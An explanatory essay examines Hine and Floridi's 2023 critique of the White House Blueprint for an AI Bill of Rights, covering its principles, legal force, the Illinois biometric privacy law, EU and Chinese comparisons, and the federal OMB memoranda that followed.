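# Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi on the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

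## What the Blueprint was and what legal force it had

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a white paper that the White House issued in October 2022. In January 2023, Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi argued that it offered a promising but flawed vision of life with artificial intelligence. They thought it might influence federal agencies, but that private companies would probably ignore it unless legislation followed.

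They made the case in a short comment in the journal *Minds and Machines*, "The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: In Search of Enaction ...". Hine had already compared American and Chinese government policy on AI in a 2022 article with Floridi, a philosopher who works mainly on the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and how it relates to knowledge and ethics. They drew on an idea from earlier papers, the "Good AI Society", meaning the picture of a desirable society with AI that a government's policy documents express. Floridi and four co-authors had used it in 2018 to compare the United States, the European Union and Britain. By 2022 a larger group that included Hine and Floridi was asking whom a government means its AI policy to benefit and how it means to bring that about. The Blueprint contains a great deal on the first question but much less on the second,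 largely because of the sort of document it is.

### From a magazine article to a white paper

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. In October 2021 its director, Eric Lander, and one of its deputy directors, Alondra Nelson, published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* in *Wired* magazine. They wrote that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and proposed a new one to guard against powerful technologies. The rights they suggested included knowing when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, and "meaningful recourse" for people whom an algorithm harms.

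They also suggested that the federal government could enforce the rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws and regulations, and that states could do the same. At a Stanford conference that autumn, Lander said the bill of rights would become the basis for regulation and legislation (TechTarget, 2021).

OSTP began with biometrics, the tools that identify people by face or voice or try to infer their emotional state. It opened an inquiry into them on 8 October 2021, the day PBS published *White House proposes tech ‘bill of rights’* (2021). A year of consultation followed, with six public panels on subjects from criminal justice to healthcare, plus listening sessions and private meetings. For *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University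 computer scientist who spent 15 months as an OSTP adviser and helped write the text. He recalled one-on-one talks with companies and with a group of high-school activists. His team also tested draft ideas on federal agencies to see whether they would find the advice useful, and he said it took time to make everyone in the government comfortable with the wording.

OSTP released the finished 73-page document on 4 October 2022. In the accompanying statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) recommended it to almost anyone. They said a project manager could use it as a checklist, a policymaker could write it into law, and a parent could take it to a school and ask what protections the children had. They also pointed to agency actions that the administration announced the same day, which they called "only a down payment on these principles". The document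 itself included none of the enforcement routes from the previous year. OSTP took no position on any pending bill and attached no conditions to federal purchasing.

### The five principles

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, and it is now archived on the Biden White House website. OSTP wrote its five principles in the second person ("You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems") and added a longer technical companion, which gives reasons for each principle, practical expectations, and examples of existing practice. The expectations are much more demanding than the principles appear on their own.

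Under the principle of *safe and effective systems*, for example, OSTP expected developers to test a system before anyone relies on it, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and to compare it with whatever it would replace. If people do the job now, the system should perform at least as well as they do, both at launch and for as long as it runs. Developers should also be willing to decide against deploying it. One of OSTP's examples was a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and tired out staff with false alarms.

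*Algorithmic discrimination protections* concern unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability or any other legally protected characteristic. Under the Blueprint, developers should test their data for proxies, which are attributes that track a protected characteristic so closely that a system can discriminate through them without data on the characteristic itself. A home zip code, for example, can stand in for race. Developers should remove any proxies they find, or at least keep them from carrying undue weight. OSTP cited a hiring tool, trained on data from a mostly male workforce, that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

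Under *data privacy*, OSTP wanted organisations to ask for consent to a specific use, for a specific period and with specific recipients, and to ask again if any of those changed. When someone withdraws consent, the organisation should delete the data and remove it from any machine-learning model it helped to train, which can be hard once training is over. The companion mentions breathing machines for sleep apnoea that sent usage data to patients' insurers without the patients' knowledge. The insurers could then refuse to pay for the machine.

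*Notice and explanation* means telling people that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and why it produced its result, with the explanation given at the time of the decision or soon after. For high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP called for using only "fully transparent models", whose behaviour someone can explain in advance. It described a lawyer whose client, an older person with disabilities, had lost home care funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). The lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

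The last principle, *human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*, would let people opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and reach a person who can correct mistakes. OSTP recognised that a human reviewer is of little use without authority. If the reviewer overrules the system, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system, reverse the effects of the old one, and guard against the same error recurring. In the example given, software confused a hospital patient's medication history with her dog's. She found the cause herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief.

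### What it covered

The Blueprint applies to (1) automated systems that (2) could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. OSTP used this two-part test instead of defining AI.

The first part is very wide. An automated system is any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how officials carry out a policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. OSTP excluded only "passive computing infrastructure" that does not influence decisions, such as web hosting, networking and data storage. Most of the limits on scope therefore come from the second part, which covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in education, housing, credit and employment; and access to services such as healthcare, banking and government benefits. A simple formula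 that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk would meet the test, but a spam filter on a private mailbox probably would not.

Venkatasubramanian defended this choice in the interview with Hendrix. He said that someone might call logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, AI when they want to sell it, but deny that it is AI when they would rather not discuss it. He thought the European Union had made a big mistake by trying to define AI in its AI Act. A government can reasonably ask who is being hurt without first defining AI.

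OSTP's definition of communities also matters to Hine and Floridi's reading. OSTP held that harm should be evaluated and redressed at the level of communities as well as individuals. It defined communities broadly, to include neighbourhoods, online and offline social networks, people who share an identity or affinity, and formal organisations. It noted that American law has long protected individuals but has sometimes struggled with harms that are most visible across a group.

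### The disclaimers

A page of legal disclaimers precedes all of this. In it, OSTP wrote that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation, and neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it. It also creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the United States, its officials "or any other person", which includes companies. A job applicant could not sue an employer or the Department of Labor for disregarding the Blueprint.

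Other laws already required some of the Blueprint's protections. For example, federal credit statutes require lenders in certain circumstances to tell people why they were refused credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken the view that this applies even when a lender uses an algorithm it does not understand. A lender who gives no reasons may therefore be violating those statutes.

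OSTP was cautious about policing and national security. Its principles do not limit what agencies may already lawfully do, and it named police and intelligence work in particular. Police might have to adjust notice, or give none, to protect their sources and methods. Defence and national security bodies would follow their own safeguards, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, and draw on the Blueprint "where feasible". This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists predictive policing, licence-plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that law enforcement was still a work in progress, an area with well-known concerns and very little governance.

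### White paper, memorandum, order, rule, statute

OSTP could not have issued anything much stronger. "We don't make laws. We don't make regulations," Venkatasubramanian said. The office even had to have lawyers present when it talked to regulators. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same interview, broadly approved of the Blueprint but thought it was probably a communications error to call a large advisory document a bill of rights.

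The US government has several stronger instruments, which differ in whom they bind, who can enforce them, and who can undo them. The table is ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | Nobody | Nobody | The issuing office or a later administration, by dropping it |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | The White House budget office and the president, from inside the executive branch | The budget office, under the same or a later president |
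| Executive order | Mainly federal officials and agencies | The president; courts can review whether it is lawful | The same or a later president; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
| Agency rule | Everyone within its terms, companies included | The agency; other parties if the underlying statute allows it | The agency, through a new rulemaking; the courts; Congress |
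| Statute | Whomever the legislature names | Agencies and prosecutors; affected people, if the statute lets them sue | The legislature, by passing another statute; the courts, if it is unconstitutional |

An OMB memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and tells agencies how to carry out a policy. The office's 2025 memorandum on AI directed agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" systems and to stop using any system whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. These duties fall on agencies, and the people affected may have no power to enforce them. Someone who loses a benefit because an agency skipped the required testing can complain to the agency and might find another law to sue under, but it is doubtful that the memorandum alone would help them in court. The memorandum also keeps a waiver process for agencies that think an application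 needs an exemption, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Memoranda can also be rescinded. PYMNTS's *White House Gives Federal Agencies Greater Flexibility in Adopting AI* reported that this one rescinded and replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to federal officials. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). People who object to an order normally challenge the officials who carry it out, because the Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. A later president can generally revoke the order with a signature.

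Agency rules are harder to make and repeal. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), responds to them, and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. A valid rule made this way binds people and courts as a statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency must repeat the procedure to repeal the rule, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. Congress can also overturn the rule by a fast-track resolution or deny the agency money to enforce it. Agencies issue guidance documents without the comment procedure.

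An agency can make rules only where Congress has given it the authority. Engler said, for example, that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, can pursue an employer who uses discriminatory hiring software but not the company that sells it.

Only a legislature can supply that missing authority, and only a statute can reliably give affected people a private right of action, which lets them sue whoever broke the rule. OSTP's own text includes a good example, the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits the personal information that federal agencies may keep. An individual can sue an agency under the act, and the court can order the agency to correct a record or, in some cases, to pay damages. State legislatures can also pass statutes of this kind and apply them to private companies. Illinois, for example, requires companies to give people written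 notice before collecting their biometric data. A state statute can be repealed, or it can be preempted, meaning that federal law displaces it.

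## The 2023 paper: its argument, its recommendations and how well they hold

The case that Hine and Floridi (2023), in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, make about enforcement takes up only a few paragraphs. It goes roughly like this:

1. The Blueprint binds nobody and contains no means of enforcement.
2. A bill of rights is supposed to guarantee rights to specific people, so it "must, by definition, be enforceable". The Blueprint therefore does not live up to its name.
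3. Federal agencies may act on it anyway, because the White House is promoting it across the government.
4. Companies probably will not, unless legislation follows. A few might volunteer, and agency frameworks "could trickle down to industry".
5. Without legislation, then, "it risks remaining a mere invitation".

The announcements about agencies included joint work by the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on hiring practices, and plans to crack down on algorithmic discrimination in finance. Hine and Floridi thought both could have tangible effects. But they noted that two reports due in 2022, one from the health department on health equity and one from the Department of Energy on responsible AI, had still not appeared in early 2023.

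The claim about companies has less support. Their only citation for it is an article that Khari Johnson wrote for *Wired* on the day of the Blueprint's release, and they do not explain why a company would ignore the document.

### Does a bill of rights have to be enforceable?

Hine and Floridi took their definition from a dictionary, and it does not quite support their argument. In September 2024, Merriam-Webster's *bill of rights* entry gave the general meaning as "a document containing a formal statement of rights", with a patients' bill of rights as the example. It then gave a narrower meaning, rights guaranteed to a people "against violation by the state". By June 2026 Merriam-Webster had made these two separate senses. The Blueprint easily fits the general meaning. The narrower one involves a guarantee, but against violations by the state, not by companies.

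Many unenforceable documents have also been called bills of rights. Baker (1992), in *The Effectiveness of Bills of Rights*, observed that Guatemala, Iran and the Soviet Union all had "wonderfully worded bills of rights" that did nothing noticeable for liberty.

Legal historians disagree about the American history. Magliocca (2016), in *The Bill of Rights as a Term of Art*, argues that Americans did not think of a bill of rights as a limit for courts to enforce until around the Second World War. Revolutionary-era state bills of rights were full of general statements, such as Virginia's that all men are "by nature equally free and independent". Alexander Hamilton thought these "would sound much better in a treatise of ethics". The modern idea owes a lot to a 1943 Supreme Court decision on compulsory flag salutes, which described the contents of a bill of rights as "legal principles to be applied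 by the courts".

In *Becoming the "Bill of Rights"*, Lash (2024) rejects much of this and presents evidence that Americans commonly called the first ten amendments the Bill of Rights long before the twentieth century. But Lash finds that, at the founding, the term meant "nothing more than a list of enumerated rights or constraints on government power". So neither historian treats enforceability as part of the term's original meaning.

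Unlike the Blueprint, the amendments became law, in 1791, but for a long time they had little practical effect. At first they bound only the national government, as the National Constitution Center's *Info Brief* explains, and the Supreme Court did not apply most of them to the states until the twentieth century. The ACLU's *The Bill of Rights* (2002) describes an "almost total lack of implementation by the courts" over the first 130 years. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Court first struck down a federal statute under the free speech and press clauses in 1965. James Madison, who drafted the amendments, had worried about this earlier, calling bills of rights "parchment barriers" that majorities in every state had repeatedly broken through, in a passage reprinted in the annotated Constitution from the government's printing office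 (GPO, 2014).

This history counts against Hine and Floridi's definition, but it would have supported the more practical claim that an unenforceable bill of rights usually achieves little. In the ACLU's account, the people whose rights were most often violated were the least able to pay a lawyer, and things improved once organisations began bringing cases for them. The ACLU was one of those organisations, so it is not a neutral source on their importance.

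Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, used the same history to defend the Blueprint in *AI Bill of Rights*. She pointed out that the articles of the original Bill of Rights were not enforceable when first drafted. But Congress sent those drafts to the states for ratification, which would make them law, and OSTP had started no such process.

### The prediction without the definition

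The forecast about companies depends only on a claim about incentives, not on the definition. It costs money to test a system before launch, explain its decisions and keep staff available to correct them, and a company that skipped these steps would face no penalty under the Blueprint. A careful company might also lose business to a careless one. The Axios article *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described an industry split between companies that wanted to develop AI responsibly and others that wanted to move as fast as possible, and concluded that the second group effectively ruled out voluntary guard rails.

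Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, written after a panel discussion in December 2022, adds another reason for legislation. Companies generally profit from AI's opacity, including from what they infer about users, so it may be too much to expect them to give that up voluntarily. The piece concludes, as Hine and Floridi did, that legislation might be the only way to secure the rights, but it explains more of the reasoning.

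Johnson had called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quoted the phrase alongside praise from the American Civil Liberties Union. Other civil-society groups welcomed the Blueprint too. The Center for Democracy and Technology considered it a step in the right direction, Makenzie Holland reported for TechTarget. But the US Chamber of Commerce complained that it "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage", WRAL TechWire reported, and asked for voluntary frameworks instead. The Blueprint was already voluntary, so the Chamber was presumably worried about what might come after it.

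Haven thought the critics had missed the point. Before the Blueprint, official thinking had centred on industry policing itself, often in the language of trust, ethics or responsibility. The Blueprint treated AI as a civil rights issue that deserved new protections in American law, which Haven considered an enormous shift. Brookings described the same document as relying on self-regulation. Both descriptions seem partly right, because OSTP stated the standard in terms of rights but left companies to decide whether to meet it. Haven did not claim that they would, and ended the op-ed by asking policymakers and legislators for specific guardrails. Haven also regretted the gaps on policing, defence and low-wage workers.

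A more serious problem with the forecast is that it leaves out existing law. Senior officials told Axios that they expected enforcement sector by sector, with the housing department, for example, investigating algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. In such cases an agency applies an old statute to a private company, which has to respond even though Congress has passed nothing new. Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections* reported "clear and demonstrated progress" of this kind in finance, healthcare and hiring, though much less on worker surveillance and access to education. Hine and Floridi mention some of the same plans but count them as federal action. Their division between a public sector that might respond and a private sector that probably will not is therefore too simple. The forecast is more plausible if it concerns what companies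 do voluntarily, where no agency already has power over them.

### The laws they recommended

The recommendations take up two sentences. Hine and Floridi hoped that the Blueprint would spur Congress to act on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 or the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, or inspire state laws on the level of the California Consumer Privacy Act or the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. (Both federal bills had in fact lapsed when the old Congress ended on 3 January 2023, about three weeks before the paper came out.) They did not say which provisions they wanted or who should enforce them, and the four differ a lot on this:

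- The *Algorithmic Accountability Act* would have made large companies assess the automated systems they use for important decisions and report to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission and state attorneys general would have enforced it.
- The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* was a general privacy bill that also prohibited discriminatory uses of personal data. Individuals could have sued under it, after a delay and with restrictions.
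- *California's act* lets people see and delete the data that companies hold on them and stop its sale. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, and state authorities enforce the rest.
- *Illinois's act* lets individuals sue over any violation.

The proposals also conflict with each other. The federal privacy bill would have preempted most of California's act, although it made an exception for Illinois's.

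Illinois is the best example of what Hine and Floridi meant by teeth. Its 2008 biometric privacy act requires companies to give notice and get consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans or other biometric data. Under the section on lawsuits (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*), anyone "aggrieved by a violation" can sue. The winner can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or actual losses if they are greater. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to change its behaviour. The fixed sums matter because the harm from one unauthorised face scan would be very hard to price. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court took a broad view of who counts as aggrieved, and federal courts held in the Facebook case that a violation of the act was a real enough injury to sue over.

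The case began in 2015 and concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that identified people in photographs that users uploaded. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook had made and stored digital templates of their faces without notice or consent. Hine and Floridi write that Facebook paid $550 million to settle, but that was the first offer, which the judge rejected. In the final order, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), the judge recalled objecting to the discount on the statutory damages and to promised changes that did not seem to require much of Facebook. Facebook added $100 million, and the court approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021, nearly two years before the paper came out.

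The corrected figure supports their argument. Each person who claimed would get at least $345, about a third of the minimum award for negligence, and around 22% of those eligible claimed, compared with a typical 4–9% in consumer cases. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default for everyone who had not opted in, and its product manager testified that the change would be global. So a state statute, private lawsuits and a sceptical judge changed a product worldwide, although it took six years.

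Illinois reduced the potential damages under the act in 2024, amending it so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person in the same way commits a single violation. Suppose an employer scans a worker's fingerprint without consent at the start of 500 shifts. If every scan counts separately, the minimum award for negligence is $500,000, but under the amendment it is $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

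It would also be hard to enforce the whole Blueprint this way. A court can fairly easily establish whether a company got consent before scanning a face. It is much harder to decide whether a hiring system has been tested enough, or whether a difference in its treatment of two groups is justified, and a fixed payment per person might be a poor remedy for such failures. This approach would probably work best for the principles of notice and consent.

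### Their judgement of the contents

Hine and Floridi liked much of OSTP's Blueprint. They approved of regulating the uses of AI instead of AI itself, and they noticed that the second-person wording addresses readers as members of the public, where other documents might have addressed them as users or consumers.

Hine and Floridi were most impressed by the Blueprint's attention to communities, which they considered unique internationally. The Obama administration had wanted a more diverse workforce to develop AI, and the first Trump administration had talked about "American values" without defining them well. OSTP wanted developers to listen to affected communities throughout a system's development, which could make the results fairer without waiting for the software industry to change whom it hires. But Hine and Floridi do not discuss how a community would get redress. The Facebook case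 combined individual claims, with a payment for each person. If a police department's software sends extra patrols to one neighbourhood, the harm to the neighbourhood is harder to divide into individual claims.

Hine and Floridi's complaints vary in strength. They called the definition of an automated system too inclusive, but conceded that the second half of OSTP's test, a meaningful effect on people, would narrow it. They thought the narrowed definition would cover only AI systems in critical applications, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary software, as Venkatasubramanian had wanted.

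Hine and Floridi also doubted the Blueprint's demand for "fully transparent" models in areas like criminal justice. They found the phrase unclear and worried that it would rule out many machine-learning systems, along with their benefits. But OSTP had explained the phrase, and by its explanation a score that adds up points for age and previous convictions would qualify, while a large neural network would not. The worry about lost benefits is fair, but its importance depends on how much better the neural network performs than the simpler score, and they gave no evidence on that.

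The complaint about surveillance is stronger. OSTP said surveillance should be avoided unless strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to the need. Hine and Floridi thought this could still permit real-time surveillance in public places, with the worst effects on groups that the authorities already watch closely. They cited a tweet by Albert Fox Cahn, a critic of police surveillance, who called the document a blueprint for "normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance". They did not mention the disclaimers for police and intelligence work, which would have been their best evidence. Brookings considered the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation, because it exempted even federal bodies such as airport security and border officers.

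They also objected that OSTP did not forbid any use of AI. It came close once, when it wrote that continuous surveillance should not be used in education, work or housing if it is likely to limit people's rights. A nonbinding document cannot really ban anything, but a list of unacceptable uses would have given legislators something to copy.

Finally, Hine and Floridi regretted that the Blueprint doesn't mention the environment. This is slightly wrong, since its appendix lists algorithms that control industrial emissions among the systems it covers. But the Blueprint doesn't discuss the energy and other resources that AI itself uses, which was their main concern.

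### The comparison with the EU and China

Hine and Floridi then compared the Blueprint with policy in the European Union and China. The EU documents were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law in force since 2018, and the AI Act, then still a draft. The Chinese documents included the country's 2021 privacy law and its rules on recommendation algorithms.

| | Blueprint | EU | China |
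|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Communities, through individual rights | The individual | Innovation and social stability |
| Surveillance | Acceptable if strictly necessary and proportionate | The draft AI Act might ban biometric identification, with exceptions | The privacy law permits mass surveillance for national security |
| Explaining decisions | A plain-language account of the system and how it reached the outcome | "Meaningful information" about the logic, though the scope of this right is uncertain | An explanation only where an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights and interests |
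| AI in criminal justice | Only "fully transparent" models | Rules on data quality, and output that the system's users can interpret | Growing use in courts, with concerns about explanations and training data |
| Promoting innovation | No new measures of note | Supervised test environments and help for small companies | Official lists of technologies to develop |

Hine and Floridi thought the Blueprint might handle explanations better than either the GDPR or the Chinese rules, because it asked for explanations that ordinary people could use and developers could mostly provide. They thought its approach to surveillance was uncomfortably close to China's. The comparison is a little unfair in both directions, since the GDPR and the Chinese rules were binding law and the Blueprint was advice. Companies could ignore its better standard on explanations, and OSTP's loose wording on surveillance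 did not authorise anyone to do anything.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with a narrower ban on biometric identification than Hine and Floridi had read about in press reports. They expected that the ban might cover identification both in real time and after the event. Article 5 of the final Act prohibits only real-time identification by or for the police in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and except in emergencies the police need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. The ban has applied since February 2025.

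Identification after the event, for example from recorded footage, is legal under the Act but counts as high-risk. Police who use it to search for a suspect generally need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, and they may not use it in an untargeted way. The EU is therefore more permissive than Hine and Floridi expected, but still much stricter than the Blueprint, under which police did not need permission.

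On explanation, the EU moved the other way. Hine and Floridi had found that the draft added only one requirement to the GDPR's vague provisions, that whoever operates a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output. Article 86 of the final Act adds a right for people subject to decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU set a later start date for this right than for the biometric ban. The GDPR has also become less vague. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an automated credit assessment, that a company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data.

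## Did federal agencies act? From the Blueprint to the rules now in force

Hine and Floridi based their hopes for the federal government on the list of agency actions in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), released with the Blueprint. Agencies had already finished some of these actions. For example, the guidance on disability discrimination by hiring software came out in May 2022, five months before the Blueprint. They had promised others for the following months, including the two reports that Hine and Floridi noticed were overdue.

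The health department had promised two documents by the end of 2022, and it isn't clear which one Hine and Floridi meant. The first was a review of the evidence on healthcare algorithms and racial disparities. Tipton, Leas and colleagues (2023) released a draft for public comment on 9 February 2023, within weeks of Hine and Floridi's paper, and published the final *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* that December. The review is poor evidence that the Blueprint influenced the department, because Congress had requested it from AHRQ, the department's research agency, in September 2020.

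The second was a "vision" for health equity, with methods for making healthcare algorithms less discriminatory. It is unclear whether the vision ever appeared, or whether the Energy Department published the responsible AI principles it had promised for autumn 2022.

The White House also promised new policies on how the government uses and buys AI. It gave no date for them, but they mattered more than either report.

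### Fifteen departments, one year later

In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) looked for signs of the Blueprint's influence in the public records of 15 federal departments. They started in October 2023, a year after its release. Only five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned it by name in any public document. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles. The Education Department, for instance, had published a report on AI in teaching that recommended human oversight and data privacy. But Lage and colleagues found it difficult to connect any of this work to the Blueprint.

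Many departments had started before the Blueprint. An advisory board had given the Defense Department ethical principles for AI in 2019, and the health department had a playbook on trustworthy AI by September 2021. According to the records, other actions had a different cause. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 as part of its plan for complying with an executive order from December 2020, during President Trump's first term. Lage and colleagues also suspected that public concern after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 influenced departments more than the Blueprint did. They judged the Blueprint's impact across the departments "limited to non-existent".

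Their study is short and exploratory, and the count of 12 departments is a little uncertain. In a footnote they name only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, which would leave 13, but in the conclusion they call Transportation the "lone laggard", which would leave 14. They also acknowledge that officials can follow advice without citing it, and that only interviews and a more systematic search could establish how much influence the Blueprint had.

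Another limit is that Hine and Floridi studied departments and mostly left out independent agencies. (They wrongly describe the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as part of the Labor Department.) Independent agencies took several of the more forceful actions on the October 2022 list. Three of the four federal bodies that issued a joint statement in April 2023 on discrimination by automated systems were outside the departments.

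The study also covers the wrong year to capture the Blueprint's main effect, which came through an order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

### How advice became agency duties

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden listed the Blueprint among the steps on which the administration would build. More importantly, the order told OMB to set minimum practices for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these had to include six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body:

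- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after launch
- providing human review and remedies for adverse decisions

Lage and colleagues mention the order as one of several similar documents that drew attention away from the Blueprint. The order may have had that effect, but its wording supplies the causal link that they could not find in departmental records.

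OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024, the last day of its 150-day deadline. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the memorandum's minimum practices or stop using any AI that did not comply.

Four of the five principles have clear counterparts in it. For safety and effectiveness, agencies had to test a system in conditions close to real use and have someone outside the development team review the results. To prevent discrimination, they had to look for proxies and for differences in performance between demographic groups. They had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, but had to explain the decision only if another rule already required it. Where practicable, they also had to offer human review and a way to opt out.

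Privacy is the exception. OMB's definition of AI risk left out the privacy of a system's training and input data, and the memorandum has no equivalent of the Blueprint's expectations on consent and deletion. OMB encouraged agencies to draw on the parts of the Blueprint it had not made mandatory, but did not require them to.

The memorandum's scope was also narrower than the Blueprint's. OMB took over the Blueprint's three areas of concern almost word for word, but it applied the practices only to AI, and only when the output was a principal basis for a decision or action. It excluded software that follows only rules written by people. For example, if an agency used machine learning on past cases to set the weights in a formula that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk, the memorandum covered the formula, however simple it was. It did not cover a formula whose weights an official had chosen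 by hand, even though that formula could harm a claimant in exactly the same way. The Blueprint would have covered both. Whether a formula counts as AI is the kind of argument over definitions that Venkatasubramanian had hoped to avoid.

But OMB was stricter on policing than OSTP had been. It presumed that crime forecasting, licence-plate readers and face recognition affected people's rights when federal law enforcement used them, as did biometric checks that determine access at the border. The minimum practices therefore applied, but investigators could delay notice, and nobody could opt out of a criminal investigation. Intelligence agencies and national security systems were exempt.

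Any agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer, a post the order created, could also waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency normally had to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

The memorandum did not apply to the states, which run many federally funded programmes. It would not have helped the person in OSTP's example who lost home care under Medicaid, because the algorithm was a state's. Biden's order dealt with such cases less directly. In it, he told the health department to publish a plan for states' use of algorithms in benefits the department oversees, covering notice to recipients and appeals to human reviewers. He also told the Agriculture Department to issue guidance for its own programmes.

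Agencies could have put similar conditions on federal grants, but OMB only encouraged this. Such conditions seem to be rare. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, cite research that found explicit AI guardrails in nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities.

### The 2025 replacement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed OMB to revise the 2024 memorandum to match, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) explains. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the memorandum, so the agencies' duties formally remained until OMB replaced it on 3 April, by which time they had been fully due for about four months.

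In March, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) had asked OMB to keep both the plain-language entries in each agency's public inventory of its AI systems and the notices to people harmed by a decision. OMB kept the inventories but dropped the notices.

OMB's new memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), retains pre-launch testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. It removes the notices and the general right to opt out, except in pilot projects, where people should be able to choose whether to take part "when possible". Pilots are otherwise exempt from the minimum practices, but someone in a small trial may now be more likely to be told about the AI than someone subject to the finished system.

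The Federation of American Scientists says the two memoranda have similar elements, but the newer one is more flexible and depends more on each agency. One example is how an agency decides that a system on OMB's list of sensitive uses does not need the safeguards. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the newer one, another suitable official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks.

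The inventories began with Trump's order of December 2020 and probably survived because Congress put them into a statute in 2022. Neither Biden nor Trump could have ended the statutory duty by replacing a memorandum. The duty to notify individuals that AI had contributed to a decision was not in a statute, and, as Gaikwad and colleagues write, it "came and went". This gives some support to Hine and Floridi's belief in legislation, although they thought it necessary mainly for companies.

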